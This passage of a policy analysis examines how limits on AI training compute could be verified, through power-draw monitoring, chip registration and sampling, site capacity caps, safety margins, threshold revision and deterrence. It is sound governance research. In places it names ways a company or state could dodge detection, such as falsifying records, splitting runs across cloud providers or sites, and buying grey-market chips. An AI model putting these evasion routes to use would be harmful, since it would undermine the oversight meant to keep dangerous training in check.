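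| Hidden H100s | IT power | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

If sites of up to 10,000 H100s can stay hidden, the lowest limit on total training compute that monitoring power draw could enforce is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a 90-day run. For a site that might escape notice for two years, it is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a state could conceal 100,000 H100s, even a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be too low to enforce this way, because such a site could exceed it in under ten months.

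Safety may require a limit well below all of these figures. The proposed treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because its authors did not expect models trained below that level with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, though they admit that nobody knows where the danger begins. A violator would need only about 320 H100s for 90 days to reach that limit. The authors consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably also relatively easy, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

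Aguirre can choose a limit whose violations are easier to detect partly because his cap is meant only to stop AI from improving itself into superintelligence. He accepts that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He thinks a limit on computing is unlikely to prevent human-level AI that could seriously disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, so he would rely on licensing and legal liability to control those systems.

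Negotiators on nuclear testing faced a similar conflict. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them until the early 1990s. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit, partly because scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic readings. The 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better measurements. A limit can therefore be useful even if inspectors can check compliance only roughly, but it invites disputes about cases near the limit.

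### Domestic laws and treaties between rivals

The conflict matters much less for a law like the EU AI Act. A run at its threshold needs about 4 MW, too little for anyone to notice from outside, but the Commission does not have to search for it. Companies report their own runs, and most of them want to sell the resulting model. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a government can require companies to keep records and can impose civil or criminal penalties on violators.

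Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the identity and plans of customers who want large amounts of computing, much as banks check their customers. They cite a $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in such checks. A fine that large could make hiding a run not worth the risk for a company, even if the regulator had only a moderate chance of discovering it.

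A dishonest company would be more likely to falsify its figures than to hide a building. It might leave part of the training out of its total, or rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole run. Electricity records would do little to expose either method, because a company that trains one model on a large campus uses far more power for other work. The company could also move the work to a country without a limit on training.

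In a treaty between rivals, the government that keeps the records may be breaking the rules. The other side then needs evidence that this government cannot easily falsify, which makes power draw more important. Inspections can still help if both sides benefit from them. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

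### Registering chips to support a lower limit

A treaty could keep a low limit by tracking chips, because inspectors would then not have to recognise small sites from outside. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model is in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the saved copies matched the training the owner had declared.

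For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one chip from a forbidden run, inspectors would need to examine this many:

chips to inspect = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips used in the run)

In a 300 MW facility with 178,000 H100s, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 18 per cent of the chips, so inspecting 12 would be enough. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.18 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine about 1,270 chips, a hundred times as many but still less than 1 per cent of the total. A low limit therefore looks practical at known sites, provided that the snapshots are genuine and the owner cannot influence the sample. However, many chips already sold lack the security features that Shavit's design needs.

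Scher and Thiergart describe another check, in which inspectors add up the work they can verify and ask whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. At the same facility, inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after accounting for about 82 per cent of the chip-hours in a 90-day period. To rule out 10²⁴, they would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent. Small errors in the records would make that very hard.

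Chip owners and manufacturers would bear most of the burden. Under the proposed treaty, each country would have 120 days to move its clusters into declared facilities. It would then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Owners of small clusters might have to put their machines in someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few individuals, but universities and start-ups often own more than that.

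The number of places to inspect could also be large. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and this count excludes smaller sites that could still power 16 H100s, which need only about 0.02 MW. The treaty would let its technical body require countries to combine their sites if there were too many to monitor.

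Unregistered chips are the main remaining route for a violator. Shavit says these chips set a minimum size for the runs his system can reliably detect. That minimum could easily exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. A grey-market order of 300 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 97 days, and an order of 2,000 could complete it in about two weeks.

### Monitoring runs below the ban

Under the proposed treaty, developers would need approval to train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to submit their code and data, use methods from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. This would be a heavy burden on researchers doing fairly modest work. A developer with 320 H100s, for example, would reach the approval threshold in less than a day.

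Monitoring would make violations easier to prove. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster that had completed 5 × 10²³ FLOP, they would not have to show that it had broken the ban or was about to, because failing to declare the run would already be a violation. Likewise, under the rule on 16 H100s, an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its chips have computed.

Officials would also learn from the approved runs how quickly algorithms were improving, because they could compare the abilities of models trained with similar amounts of computing. But a developer who planned to break the ban would not apply for approval. Monitoring therefore doesn't help officials find the building that houses a hidden run, though it does make the run easier to prosecute once somebody finds it.

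### Limiting the capacity of a site

A limit on each site's capacity would be easier to verify from power draw than a limit on a training run, because a verifier would not need to know how long the chips had been working. It would also apply before training began, so inspectors who found more chips than the limit allowed could act at once.

If governments applied the limit in *A Narrow Path* to whole sites, they would burden companies that run large data centres for permitted work. The Abilene site has a capacity of about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a hundred times that limit, so its owner would have to remove 99 per cent of the chips or show that they could not work together.

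Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could leave the chips in place but divide them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data to move between groups, but would struggle to train one large model. A group of 128 H100s would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

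Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that slow connections will remain an obstacle, because newer training methods need less communication. These methods could also let a violator split a run across several sites, each within the limit. Governments would then also need a combined limit for all sites, and inspectors would have to compare records from different sites to enforce it.

### Leaving a margin below the dangerous level

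If the legal limit is far below the level at which models become dangerous, a verifier can tolerate missing small violations. Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but models become dangerous only at 10²⁶. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would break the law within a month but would need about eight years to train a dangerous model. A site with 10,000 H100s would need less than ten months. The verifier would mainly have to find sites of the larger size, which power draw can still help detect if the owner has not disguised the building.

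Because training runs get harder to hide as they draw more power, there is good reason to set the limit lower than power monitoring alone can enforce. Small violations may go undetected within the margin between that limit and a dangerous scale, which is acceptable as long as any violation large enough to be dangerous would also be large enough to notice.

The margin would require law-abiding developers to give up models that might have been safe and useful. The proposed treaty would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, which the proposal estimates used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would let people keep using these models but would restrict further training of them. As a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, the proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the signatories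 scrap dozens of warships.

Nobody can measure the margin. If training runs became dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the site with 1,000 H100s would need only about nine and a half months to reach that level. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a hundredfold margin would be gone in a little over four years.

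### Revising the limit as technology improves

Governments could lower the limit on a schedule to preserve the margin. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law. Under the proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

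Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could adjust the limit based on broad tests of AI capability. For example, if a new model matched the best previous score with half the computation, the panel would have a reason to halve the limit. The panel would still keep a large safety margin, because such tests are imprecise and it would have no results from models that a violator had trained in secret.

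Progress can come in sudden jumps. The proposed treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A panel that met once a year might learn of a similar advance only after a violator had used it. Developers would also have to buy equipment without knowing whether they could use it under next year's limit.

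Lowering the limit also makes runs at the limit harder to detect from their power draw. At the rates of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, the power needed for such a run would fall almost fivefold a year. If the limit started at 10²⁶ FLOP, the power needed would drop from 42 MW to 10 MW in about 11 months. If it started at 10²⁷, reaching 10 MW would take about two years and five months. Regular revision could keep a limit safe, but inspectors would have to rely more and more on chip records.

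### Whether imperfect detection is enough

A verifier does not have to be certain of catching a violation in order to prevent it. Shavit assumes that a developer will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. For such a developer, even a moderate risk of discovery may be enough. In a simple model, a violator gains something if the run stays hidden and loses something if the verifier finds it. The violation stops being worthwhile when:

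detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If a violator would gain as much from escaping detection as it would lose from being caught, a detection probability above 50 per cent deters it. If the loss is nine times the gain, anything above 10 per cent does. A government could therefore make up for weak detection with severe penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of access to chips. Nuclear inspections offer some support for this. Shavit credits them with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although countries have built weapons despite the system.

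Those proposing the treaty consider that record inadequate for superintelligence. They think a single superintelligence created by anyone could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so even one failure would be unacceptable. If ten projects each had a 10 per cent chance of going undetected, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be 65 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would still be almost 10 per cent.

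This argument is strongest if one missed run would be enough to create a superintelligence. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP almost certainly would not be, since developers had already trained dozens of larger models by 2025. The treaty would still presume that any unauthorised development above its limits was aimed at superintelligence, which could justify a strong response even to a small violation that would not be catastrophic. With a wide margin, a violator would need a much larger run or several years to reach superintelligence, giving the verifier more chances to intervene.

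Deterrence is less reliable if a government values success very highly. If success matters nine times as much to it as avoiding the penalty, the detection probability has to exceed 90 per cent to deter it. The penalty also has to come before the project succeeds, because a state that already had a decisive advantage might be able to ignore sanctions. But a government that believed superintelligence would escape its control would have little to gain from building it, so a much lower detection probability might be enough.

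Suspicion can weaken deterrence too. According to the treaty proposal, leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that believed its rival was already cheating might start a hidden project of its own, even if it expected inspectors to find it eventually.
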